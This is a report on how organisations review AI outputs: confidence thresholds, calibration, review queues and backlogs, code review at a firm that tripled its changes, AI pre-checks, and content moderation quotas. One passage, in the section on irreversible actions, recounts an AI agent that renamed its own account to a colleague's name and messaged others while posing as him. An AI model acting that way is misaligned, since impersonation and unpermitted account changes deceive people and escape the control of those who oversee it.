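Every certification had three sign-offs. The supervisor was supposed to repeat the employee's search, but one supervisor admitted certifying steps they had not carried out. The third official only had to confirm that the other two had signed. Dozens of clerks also had no access to a database they were required to search. More layers of approval would not have helped them find the claimant. (The watchdog looked only at mail that staff had certified as unidentifiable, so its 21% tells us nothing about the millions of packets that automation routed.)

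### Setting a confidence threshold

The selection rule gives a minimum confidence score for skipping review. In the office example, a 30-second check of a routine item is worth doing if the item has more than an 11% chance of being misrouted. For an appeal, the figure is 0.09%. If the scores are accurate, routine items can skip review at 89% confidence, while appeals need 99.91%. A single threshold for both would waste time on routine items or leave too many appeals unreviewed.

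*Corporate IT-support Help-Desk Process Hybrid-Automation Solution with Machine Learning Approach* (2019) describes a company that set a separate threshold for each category of email, which raised accuracy to 85.6%. Higher thresholds also reduced the number of emails the model classified. The model handled about 61% of all emails, fixed rules handled another 20%, and people sorted the rest.

A new system has no track record for setting thresholds, so courts have tended to start with a narrow group of documents and review them heavily. *Improving document processing with automation*, from the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC), describes how Texas courts began with one type of case. The software got about 60% of filings right at first and almost 95% after training on the courts' own data, and staff gradually reviewed less. NCSC calls the later rate better than human performance but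 gives no accuracy figure for staff. Brunette's *Humanizing Justice* reports 98% to 99% accuracy in Palm Beach County, Florida, where employees began with a few low-risk document types and audited every document the software organised.

Results are not always this good. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports on a Department of Veterans Affairs system that reads documents such as death certificates and generates decisions on death benefits. The department's watchdog sampled 150 claims and estimated that 83% of 12,500 automated claims contained an error. An organisation that reduced review because courts had reached 95% would be relying on evidence about a different task.

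### When confidence scores mislead

A confidence score is *calibrated* if, for example, about 95% of the outputs scored at 95% are correct. Suppose a system reports 98% confidence in drafts that are right only 90% of the time. These drafts would skip review under a threshold of 5% error risk, although the formula would give each of them 21 minutes at θ = 1. An organisation can correct this fairly easily by checking past outputs at each score and using the error rate it finds.

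A confidence score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones is harder to fix. If a system reports 98% confidence in almost every answer, recalibrating can reveal the true average error rate, but it can't show which items to check.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answers. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, below which a person would take over. They used the other half to test whether the system and its reviewers together would reliably reach 76% accuracy.

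On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach the target, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The difference came from the confidence scores. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet 5 scored the right one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing.

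This pair shows how large the gap can be, but it may not be typical, because Chatrath and colleagues chose two systems with similar accuracy and different scores. The exact percentages also depend on which thresholds are available. Qwen-3.7-Plus had better scores than MiniMax-M3 and the same accuracy, yet it needed more review (61.9% against 33.9%) because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only way to meet the target was to send every case to a person.

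A bigger caveat is that nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would settle 90% of them correctly. Sonnet 5's policy would still have passed if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's needed them to be right 81% of the time. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. That is partly because reviewers assumed to be right 90% of the time leave little room above 85%, especially with the five-point safety margin the researchers added.

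Sending doubtful items to a person improves accuracy only if the person does better on those items than the system. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) illustrates this with simulated reviewers for an environmental classifier that was 92.7% accurate without review. Reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised accuracy to 93.6%, while those who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. Bartolucci and Vivo's formula can't produce a drop in accuracy, because it assumes that review only removes errors.

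The same work shows that the case for review depends heavily on the cost of a miss. The system with review cost about 3% more than full automation when misses were cheap, but 78.4% less when they were 20 times as costly.

Another option is to send the item to a person without the AI's answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and a diagnostic model. The model made 135 predictions, and the researchers could withhold 28 on which it was right only 10% of the time. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians also missed more conditions that were present. The researchers used the right answers to identify most of the bad predictions, so a real confidence score would do worse at finding them.

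### Harms without a price, and actions nobody can undo

K is hard to estimate when the harm is a missed diagnosis or a family losing its income, but a rough estimate is often enough. The 30-second check on an appeal is worthwhile if a misrouted appeal does more than about 19 minutes' worth of harm. People who disagree widely about how much harm a missed deadline does can still agree that it exceeds that threshold.

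An organisation can also decide how much risk it will accept and calculate the review time from that. With κ = 2 per hour, reducing a 20% error risk to 0.1% takes about 2 hours and 39 minutes. The limit still implies a value for harm, since at θ = 1 accepting a risk of 0.1% is the same as setting K at 500 hours of reviewer time. But a manager may find it easier to defend a limit on risk than a value for an injury. Chatrath and colleagues similarly allow a separate limit on the probability of severe failures.

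How much review an item seems to need depends on whose losses the organisation counts. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI looks cheaper than it is when customers or other departments bear the cost of its errors. One veteran in VA OIG's review lost about $34,782 because staff wrongly certified a claim as unidentifiable. If the department counted only its own costs, that error would look like a saving.

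Some outputs need review because nobody can reverse them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", messaged someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would not have changed the account name back, just as it would not recover a payment. The paper separately examines 95 failed runs and finds that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35. The main reason it would not have been enough in the others is that the agent would have repeated the same faulty plan.

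It is therefore safer to review every payment, deletion and final refusal before it takes effect, whatever its confidence score. Sometimes an organisation can reduce K instead of adding review. For example, delaying a message by ten minutes gives staff a chance to stop it. In June 2026 the VA changed its manual so that mail certified as unidentifiable stays viewable indefinitely, which at least makes a late correction possible.

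### Review tiers in practice

Most organisations sort items into a few *review tiers* and give every item in a tier the same depth of review, instead of calculating a separate review time for each item. *When to Trust the Map* (2026) describes three tiers for a system that matches known software vulnerabilities in vehicles to types of attack. The system confirms a match automatically if its calibrated confidence is high enough, sends less certain matches and their evidence to an analyst, and holds others until more evidence is available. The operator can shift work between tiers by changing the thresholds, without retraining the model. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) notes that organisations still lack practical guidance on setting such thresholds, despite a large theoretical literature.

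The holding tier is easy to overlook but useful. If a draft refers to an attachment nobody can find, another ten minutes of review won't help, and approving the draft would be a guess.

The UK's visa service is a cautionary example, although its "streaming tool" sorted applications for people to decide and did not draft anything. The tool rated each application red, amber or green for risk. According to the government's *Network consolidation ICIBI formal response*, a list of nationalities was one of several criteria for choosing which applications got extra scrutiny. Critics believed the tool discriminated against some applicants.

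EIN, an immigration-law information service, quotes inspectors who were confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications. But the inspectors also drew attention to the officers' daily "expectation" levels and to grant rates of nearly 100%. Such rates may mean that the applications were sound or that officers with a daily target barely looked at them. The Home Office said it ran daily random checks from April 2017 that included approved green cases. EIN later reported that the Home Office suspended the tool in 2020 after legal action and introduced an interim system for routing applications.

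Tiers can also reinforce themselves. Reviewers find more faults in the items they examine closely, so if the organisation uses those findings to update its risk ratings, the same groups will keep looking risky. Fixed tiers have another weakness when people try to evade review, as in fraud or content moderation. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that people who learn the threshold can stay just below it, and suggest making some of the checks random.

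### Telling reviewers that the stakes are high

Managers may hope that people will check an item more carefully when they know it is in a high-risk tier. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 52 people recruited online. Participants diagnosed a made-up bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with AI suggestions, which were wrong for 12 of the 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild, and its members could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other group read that it was life-threatening, and its members could earn £4.50 but had to be more accurate to get it.

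With AI suggestions, the high-stakes group took longer per image than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions. When a participant's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time in the low-stakes group and 33% in the high-stakes group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

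In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer. Johnson concludes that in the high-stakes group, longer deliberation went with more reliance on wrong advice. But the two estimated effects cancel out almost exactly, which suggests that the benefit of extra time disappeared.

The experiment was small, and the participants were not experts. Each group faced the same stakes throughout, so we don't know what happens when a few serious items appear in an ordinary queue. Still, the experiment gives little support for relying on a red warning label. A reviewer who can't tell whether an appeal is late needs the rules on deadlines, and a warning might only make them more inclined to defer to the machine.

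### Assigning items to reviewers

When review hours are fixed, the team should start with the checks that prevent the most harm per minute, even if other items are riskier. A 2-minute check that prevents 10 minutes of harm should come before a 12-minute check that prevents 24. The team works down the list until time runs out. The harm prevented per minute by the last check that fits is a practical estimate of θ.

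Assignment gets harder when reviewers differ. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) represents capacity as a grid with a row for each batch of work, such as a day's items, and a column for each reviewer. Each cell gives the maximum number of items that reviewer can take from that batch. Limits need to apply to each batch because a workload that is manageable over a month may still be impossible on a given day.

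Suppose a batch has ten appeals and ten routine items, and two reviewers can take ten items each. The senior reviewer catches 95% of the errors in both kinds. The junior reviewer catches 90% in routine items but only 60% in appeals. If each item goes, as it arrives, to the better reviewer who still has room, the senior reviewer gets the first ten, and perhaps only five of those are appeals. By the office's figures, leaving the other five appeals to the junior reviewer adds about half an hour of expected harm. Assigning the whole batch at once would give all ten appeals to the senior reviewer.

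*FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for testing assignment methods on fraud detection, lets researchers vary how many items each reviewer can take and how many reviewers are absent. It also includes some simulated reviewers who tend to agree with the model. An assignment method based only on free capacity would send them as much work as the others, even though they would rarely correct the model's errors.

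Both approaches measure capacity in items, so a team whose cases vary a lot in length would need to put units of work in the grid instead.

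## What happens when outputs arrive faster than they can be checked

The four reviewers with 480 items and 1,440 minutes had a coverage ratio of exactly 1. At that ratio, a team's backlog will tend to keep growing if items arrive at random times and the team carries unfinished ones over to the next day. Reviewers lose a few minutes whenever the queue is empty, and they can't get those minutes back when ten items arrive together.

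### How a queue builds up

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, starts from the arrival rate (how many items come in per hour) and the service time (how long an item takes once someone starts on it). Multiplying them gives the hours of work that arrive each hour. Dividing that by the team's capacity gives the *utilisation*, the share of time that reviewers are busy. Utilisation is the inverse of the coverage ratio, so a coverage ratio of 1.25 means a utilisation of 80%.

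The table is for one reviewer with the same mix of work as before. Nine out of ten items take 2 minutes each, and the tenth takes 12.

| Items arriving per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before review starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 19.8 | 99% | About 5 hours |

Increasing arrivals from 18 to 19 items an hour more than doubles the wait. At 80% utilisation, the reviewer has 12 spare minutes an hour, so if a run of hard items puts them half an hour behind, they catch up in about two and a half hours. At 95%, they have 3 spare minutes an hour and need about ten hours to catch up, by which time more hard items have usually arrived.

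These are long-run averages, and a queue at 99% could take weeks to reach its average. Items would also wait less if four reviewers shared one queue, because each item would go to whoever is free first. But waits would climb just as steeply near full capacity.

### Quicker tasks and a longer queue

Bartolucci and Vivo treat the whole team as a single server and use a standard formula for the average wait:

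W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

Here ρ (rho) is the utilisation. The first factor measures congestion, and is 1 at 50% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. In the second factor, c² measures how much the time per task varies. It is the variance divided by the square of the average, so it is 0 if every task takes equally long. It is 1 for the mix in the table. The last factor is the average human time per task, m, divided by the hours of attention the team supplies per hour, C. W doesn't include the time the team then spends on the task.

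Uneven review times increase waiting because everything that arrives during a long review has to wait for it to end. One 12-minute review therefore causes more waiting than six 2-minute reviews spread over the hour.

The formula assumes that items arrive independently of one another. For items that come in bursts, Bartolucci and Vivo use an approximation that replaces the 1 in the second factor with a measure of how bursty the arrivals are. A value of 3 would double every wait in the table.

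In their main example, a person takes 1 hour on average to do a task by hand, with little variation (c² is 0.10). With AI, a reviewer checks each draft for half an hour. In 15% of cases an error escapes, and repairing it takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes on average. The average time per task is then 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33, or 0.85 hours, but c² rises to 1.25. With C set at 1, the formula gives these waits:

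| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.7 | 77 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 0.76 | 105 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 0.9 | 297 minutes | 187 minutes |

Tasks wait longer with AI when fewer than about 0.76 arrive an hour, even though the average task takes 15% less human time. Most tasks take half an hour, but the 15% that need repair take almost three hours each and delay everything behind them. Above that rate, the team working by hand is so close to capacity that the saving in human time matters more than the variation between tasks. If an error escaped in only 5% of tasks instead of 15%, waits would be shorter with AI at every arrival rate.

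The penalty is smaller than it appears in the table once we include the time spent on the task itself. The average task then finishes later with AI only when about 0.48 to 0.67 tasks arrive an hour, and the delay is about a minute. In the model, the team repairs each error straight after the review. If repairs return later as separate jobs, as complaints do, the same formula puts the crossover at about 0.5 arrivals an hour.

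A more important assumption is that AI leaves the number of tasks unchanged. A team that receives 0.7 tasks an hour and does them by hand has an average wait of 77 minutes. If easier drafting raises arrivals to 1.1 tasks an hour, the average wait with AI is almost 14 hours, and above about 1.18 tasks an hour the backlog grows without limit.

AI can also help a team that is already overloaded. If 1.1 tasks arrive each hour and each takes an hour by hand, the team can never catch up without AI. In the model, it can catch up by sending more than 61% of tasks through AI. The system's drafting speed does not affect this result, because AI-drafted tasks take up the team's time only in review and repair.

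### Why a backlog lowers scrutiny

Under the selection rule, reviewers check a draft when its risk exceeds a threshold, which rises with the cost of their time. That cost rises with the backlog, but reviewing drafts also adds to the backlog, so Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the cost that is consistent with the backlog it produces.

In one comparison, two workflows each receive 0.75 tasks an hour, but drafts look risky more often in the second. Utilisation is 50% in the first workflow and 62% in the second, and the average wait is 45 minutes in the first and 106 in the second. The chance of error above which a draft gets reviewed also rises, from 10.6% to 32.9%, so a draft with a 20% chance of being wrong gets 19 minutes of review in the first workflow and none in the second. For a draft with a 50% chance of being wrong, review time falls from 47 minutes to 13.

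The team therefore checks each risky draft less when there are more risky drafts. Bartolucci and Vivo expect this at peak hours and at the end of a quarter, when more cases arrive and more of them are difficult.

The reviewers in the model skip drafts because checking them would delay other work, not because of a cognitive bias. They are never tired or complacent, and they judge the risk of each draft correctly. Training people to resist automation bias wouldn't reduce the skipping, but adding reviewer time would.

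The result comes from a model with illustrative numbers, and nobody has measured such a threshold in a real team. The model also makes a questionable simplification by tripling the value of the team's time while keeping the harm from an escaped error fixed. In this example the same team spends 1.5 hours on a repair, so that harm should grow too, which would make checking more worthwhile. The threshold would still rise, but by less.

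### Can capacity keep up with growth?

Naito considers a load that grows every year. If it grows at a compound rate g while the organisation adds the same amount of capacity each year, the load eventually exceeds capacity however large the initial margin. It happens at the time t that solves

(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

where s is the initial coverage ratio and a is the capacity added each year, as a share of the initial capacity. For example, a team with twice the capacity it needs, 30% annual growth in load and 15% of its initial capacity added each year would run out in about 4.7 years.

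Adding review capacity delays overload only briefly. If outputs grow 30% a year and there is no further hiring, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the review load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing growth from 30% to 15% nearly doubles whatever time is left, which is why Naito prefers limits on incoming outputs.

The algebra is right, but the team never runs out of capacity if that capacity also grows at a compound rate, at least as fast as load. Naito doubts that an organisation could train reviewers that quickly. The argument also assumes that anyone can submit work, as at a patent office, whereas a company that uses AI to draft its own letters can draft fewer. Among the main examples here, content moderation fits the argument best, because users decide how much to post.

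The weakest premise is that growth will keep compounding. At 30% a year, the load would be almost 14 times as large after a decade. Naito's most striking example is the Japanese patent system, where applications jumped from 30,507 in November 2025 to 82,188 in December, according to the Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). Trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, although Herrera and Criado (2026), in *AI and the patent system*, found no convincing official explanation.

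The surge didn't last. The Japan Patent Office's *特許出願等統計速報* (2026), a later edition of the same statistics, reports 20,776 applications for January, 2.8% fewer than a year earlier. Applications were up 2.2% year on year in February and 1.0% in March. US applications fell 9% in 2025, according to IFI CLAIMS's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026). Patentology's *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI* (2026) reports that standard applications in Australia fell 0.4% while provisional ones surged. Provisional applications are placeholders that nobody examines unless the applicant follows up.

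Some fields are growing faster. Naito cites a 33.5% rise in mathematics preprints between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Another study found that researchers who took up AI writing tools raised their output by 24% to 89%, but Naito acknowledges that this is a one-time increase, not an annual rate.

A single burst of applications can still cause years of delay. Japan received about 52,000 more patent applications in one December than in the December before, roughly two months' worth. If applicants requested examination of all the extra applications, an office already working at 95% of capacity would need about three years to clear them. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* describes no major change in the time to a first decision. However, applicants have three years to request examination, so much of the December work may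 not have reached examiners yet.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies have been among the first to see AI produce work faster than people can review it. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of changes the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

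| | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of changes (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Since the total more than tripled, these percentages imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment doubled. It seems each reviewer could carefully review only a fixed amount, so the extra changes were either approved without comment or not reviewed by anyone.

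The AI-written changes were no less likely to get human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, which suggests that the decline came from volume rather than trust in AI. Part of the decline was deliberate, because late in the period the company began to let AI review and approve some changes automatically.

When the backlog peaked in 2025, the slowest tenth of all changes took at least 66 hours, a threshold that later fell. For changes that got a written human comment, the same threshold rose from about 63 hours before the surge to 114 at the peak, and it was still about 73 in 2026. The company had recovered its overall speed by sending fewer changes through careful review, so a manager who tracked only the overall time would have thought the problem was solved.

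It is unclear whether quality suffered. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. This is fair evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects that surface later and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had generous AI budgets, and did not use random assignment.

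Review is more uneven in public code projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, throughout the period studied, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people running fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%, so much of the unreviewed work may come from a few very productive users.

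*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes in popular projects and human participation in only 16%. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a record, so the true share with human oversight is probably higher.

Some evidence suggests that people skip reviewing changes they consider safe, as the threshold model predicts. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that sometimes skipped review did so for 69% of agent-written changes to tests but only 25% of bug fixes. Review of agent-written changes was also becoming more common. Changes to tests may not be safer, though, since a faulty test can hide errors elsewhere.

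### What the remedies cost

Near full capacity, small changes have large effects in both directions. These are the waits for the reviewer who receives 19 items an hour:

| Change | Average wait |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57 minutes |
| 10% more reviewer time | 17 minutes |
| 10% fewer items | 18 minutes |
| Every item takes exactly 3 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Each item takes 10 seconds longer | Grows without limit |

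Adding reviewers works very well for a team just short of capacity. But it requires spending on wages and time for training, and teams are often short of senior people, who can't be hired quickly. The software company increased its number of reviewers by half and still fell behind. Even when hiring closes the gap, the team can fall behind again if output increases further.

When a system delivers many outputs at once, smaller batches shorten the wait for review. If it drafts 60 replies at once and each takes 3 minutes to check, the average draft waits almost an hour and a half. If the drafts arrive in batches of ten, half an hour apart, the average wait is under 14 minutes. But this helps the customer only if the system drafts replies as messages come in. If it holds back finished drafts and releases them ten at a time, customers wait just as long, and the reviewer can't see the delay before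 release.

With code or long documents, reducing the batch size can also mean making each item smaller. At the software company, reviewers had more changes to read, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion. Splitting them up would make each easier to check, but reviewers would have to recall the context more often.

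#### Slowing or capping the output

An organisation that runs its own AI can slow it down, but then less of the work it wanted gets done. Sometimes that loss is small. The New York system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never received a reply. It could have produced far fewer drafts if it had been able to predict which messages needed an answer.

An institution can limit how much each outside contributor submits. The preprint server arXiv now allows two new papers a month per submitter. Naito expects people to respond to such limits by putting more into each submission, so the number of submissions would stay constant but each would take longer to check. Limits can also shift the checking to others. The Decoder reports that arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, which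 leaves journals and conferences to check them.

Naito proposes combining submission limits with a complexity score and a cap on reviewers' hours, such as 100 hours a week for the whole office. In a simulation, this combination delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. However, the input ranges were assumptions, and the advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to evade the score within about six years.

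Capping reviewers' hours protects the quality of review but doesn't shorten the queue. If 105 hours of work come in each week and reviewers do 100, the backlog grows by 5 hours a week. After a year it reaches 260 hours, and a new submission waits more than two and a half weeks. Naito sees an advantage in this because people can see a growing queue and argue about it, whereas a decline in scrutiny is easy to miss.

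#### Holding items until someone has reviewed them

When every output must wait for review, overload causes delays rather than letting outputs take effect unchecked. This suits payments and deletions, but for a patient with chest pain, a late answer may be worse than an imperfect one. Customers who wait too long may also write again or phone, which adds to the load.

Urgent items can have their own queue, although that lengthens the wait for everything else. Naito suggests defining such queues by the formal type of case, so that nobody has to judge its content first. An organisation should be wary of releasing items automatically after a set time, because when the team falls behind, items will go out unreviewed without anyone having decided that they should.

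### Letting AI check first

A second AI system can look for errors before a person does. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI-generated video ads for products in an online catalogue. AI judges flagged possible problems, such as a suitcase with a wheel in the wrong place, and five reviewers accepted or rejected each finding. The main round covered 120 ads, divided into 562 scenes.

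Reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's findings. But on a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, only 46% of its flags were correct. Reviewers may therefore have accepted many false alarms, though the two figures can't confirm this because they come from different samples.

Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the two figures need not conflict, because a larger share of flags will be right when more scenes are defective. The judge flagged 70% of scenes in the main round and 47% in the separate set. If it distinguished defective scenes from sound ones equally well in both, a rough calculation suggests that about 65% of the main round's scenes were defective and more than 80% of the flags were right. Accepting 75% of the flags would then be reasonable.

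Reviewers marked far fewer defects without the findings. On 60 of the ads, most reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes when the findings were on screen. Two reviewers who later saw the same ads without the findings marked 26% on average. One of them had reviewed the ads both ways, and marked 57% with the findings and 19% without. Either people miss more than half of the defects unaided, or the findings lead them to mark scenes that are fine. Nobody labelled the main round's scenes independently, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

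The findings may also have kept reviewers alert. Without them, the reviewer who saw the ads both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the same reviewer marked 61% of scenes in those ads at first and 59% at the end.

The AI check made reviews longer, which is a problem for a team with a backlog. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the AI's findings and 2.9 minutes without them, because reviewers had to consider each flag. A team that was just keeping up would have fallen behind. The extra time alone didn't explain the additional marks. Reviews without findings that took at least 4.1 minutes marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for most reviewers who had findings on the same ads.

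An AI check saves reviewers time only if they can skip what it passes, and skipping would have been risky with these ads. In 60 of the 88 reviews where a person found a problem with the script, the AI script judge had passed the ad. Agarwaal and colleagues therefore ask reviewers every question, whether or not a judge has flagged anything.

Some software projects already use AI to review changes that AI wrote. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined changes to the instruction files that guide coding agents and found that AI had both written and reviewed 15.6% of 2,675 changes, and that 5.5% had no human reviewer. Naito objects that someone accountable for the result has to know how reliable the AI checker is, and finding that out also takes human time.

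## Quotas and accuracy targets in content moderation

Meta's software checks posts on Facebook and Instagram against the company's rules. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software may remove a post that it rates as nearly certain to break a rule, and it sends less certain cases to human reviewers. Reviewers once spent most of their time on reports from users, many of which concerned minor or harmless posts, so Meta now uses software to rank the posts that need review, whether users or software flagged them. The software also sends each of these posts to reviewers who know its language and subject, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*.

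Reviewers then work through a queue. In Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Second Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2022), two former TikTok moderators allege that TikTok sends each reported video to two moderators, who decide whether to leave it up, remove it or mute it, and tag it from a list that changes almost daily.

Users who disagree with a decision can usually appeal. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. It doesn't say who decides appeals over individual posts.

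The platform controls what enters the queue, how many posts a moderator should review and how long breaks last. The TikTok moderators allege that the software flagged any time they spent away from the videos, and that they lost pay if they exceeded their breaks. If the target is a daily total or an average, moderators can still spend two minutes on a difficult post by hurrying through several easy ones. A fixed maximum time per post stops them from shifting time between posts in this way.

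### What the quotas come to

The best-known quota figures come from lawsuits, interviews and one research report. WSKG's *Former TikTok moderators sue over emotional toll of 'extremely disturbing' videos* describes the first version of a lawsuit against TikTok, which alleged that moderators had at most 25 seconds per video and had to be more than 80% accurate. The later version of the suit alleges quotas of up to 1,000 videos a day. TikTok declined to comment on the suit.

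Workers at Sama, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, have described a target of 50 seconds per ticket (one post to review), but this figure is unconfirmed. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 600 to 800 items a day from *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020). A moderator in Colombia told Equidem, a human rights group, that a normal shift meant 700 to 1,000 cases, according to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025).

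The table assumes an eight-hour day for every figure except TikTok's 1,000 videos. For that figure it uses 10.5 hours, because the lawsuit describes a 12-hour day with an hour and a half of breaks.

| Reported quota | Status | Items per hour | Seconds per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 25 seconds a video | Allegation in a US lawsuit | At least 144 | 25 or less |
| Up to 1,000 videos a day | Allegation in the same lawsuit | 95 | 38 |
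| 50 seconds a ticket | Workers' accounts, unconfirmed | 72 | 50 |
| 600–800 items a day | Research report | 75–100 | 36–48 |
| 700–1,000 cases a shift | One worker's testimony | 88–125 | 29–41 |

The Colombian moderator said that the quota left an average of 7 to 12 seconds per case, but 1,000 cases spread over eight hours would allow about 29 seconds each. At 12 seconds each, they would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

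Breaks explain only part of the gap. TBIJ's *TikTok workers sue employer over 'union-busting' firings* (2025) describes moderators in Turkey who get an hour and 45 minutes of breaks per shift. With those breaks, an eight-hour shift would still leave more than 22 seconds per case. The Colombian moderator may have been describing one especially fast queue, or software loading may take up the rest of the time.

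The later TikTok complaint has the same problem. It cites 1,000 videos a day at 15 seconds each, or just over four hours of viewing in a 10.5-hour day. The lawyers took those figures from a press investigation of moderators earning $10 a day, so the figures may not describe the American workplace.

Barrett's figure is also hard to reconcile with Facebook's staffing. VentureBeat's *NYU study* reports Barrett's estimate that users and software flagged more than 3 million items a day. VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content* reports that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers. If five in seven worked on a given day, each would have had about 280 items to review. Two reviews per item would raise that to 560, so either many posts got more than one review or the quota of 600 to 800 applied only to the busiest queues.

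### When accuracy means agreement

An accuracy target is supposed to stop moderators from rushing. The TikTok lawsuit mentions targets of 80% and up to 90%, and the moderators in Turkey told TBIJ they must score at least 94%. A moderator who reviews 1,000 videos a day can make 60 mistakes a day and still meet the 94% target.

Together, quotas and accuracy targets favour whichever answer is quick and usually scored as correct. If nine in ten posts in a queue break no rule, a moderator who leaves everything up will be 90% accurate without catching a single violation, however fast they work. The platform would notice only if it measured accuracy on violations separately.

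Another problem is how platforms decide what counts as correct. In Turkey, a moderator's accuracy is how often they agree with a separate team. The American moderators allege that they had to match the tags TikTok's own staff would have chosen.

Suppose the auditor is wrong about one post in ten. A moderator who judges every post correctly will agree with the auditor 90% of the time and fail a 94% accuracy target, while one who has learned to predict the auditor will score 100% despite being wrong about one post in ten. Predicting is probably also faster, because the moderator only has to know how auditors usually treat sarcastic remarks, not work out what each one means. The journalist Casey Newton reported in 2019 that Facebook's contractors in Phoenix could fire moderators for a handful of errors a week.

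Scoring moderators on their agreement with auditors still has good arguments behind it, because users should get the same treatment whoever reviews their post, and auditors probably know the rules better than a new moderator. Meta told the Oversight Board, which reviews some of its moderation decisions, that under one of its policies it removes content when the user's intent is unclear. It prefers that reviewers not infer intent, partly to reduce subjectivity and bias.

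But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. In the same case, two reviewers removed a post they should have left up under an exception for reporting. Meta couldn't explain why they removed it, and noted that moderators don't have to record their reasons.

### Can platforms afford human review of hate speech?

Tonneau and colleagues sampled 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed owners. The sample covered eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three trained native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's policy. About 0.29% were hateful, which suggests roughly 225,000 new hateful tweets a day in the eight languages.

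Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and users may have deleted some of the rest themselves. Twitter appeared no more likely to remove violent or widely shared hate than other hate.

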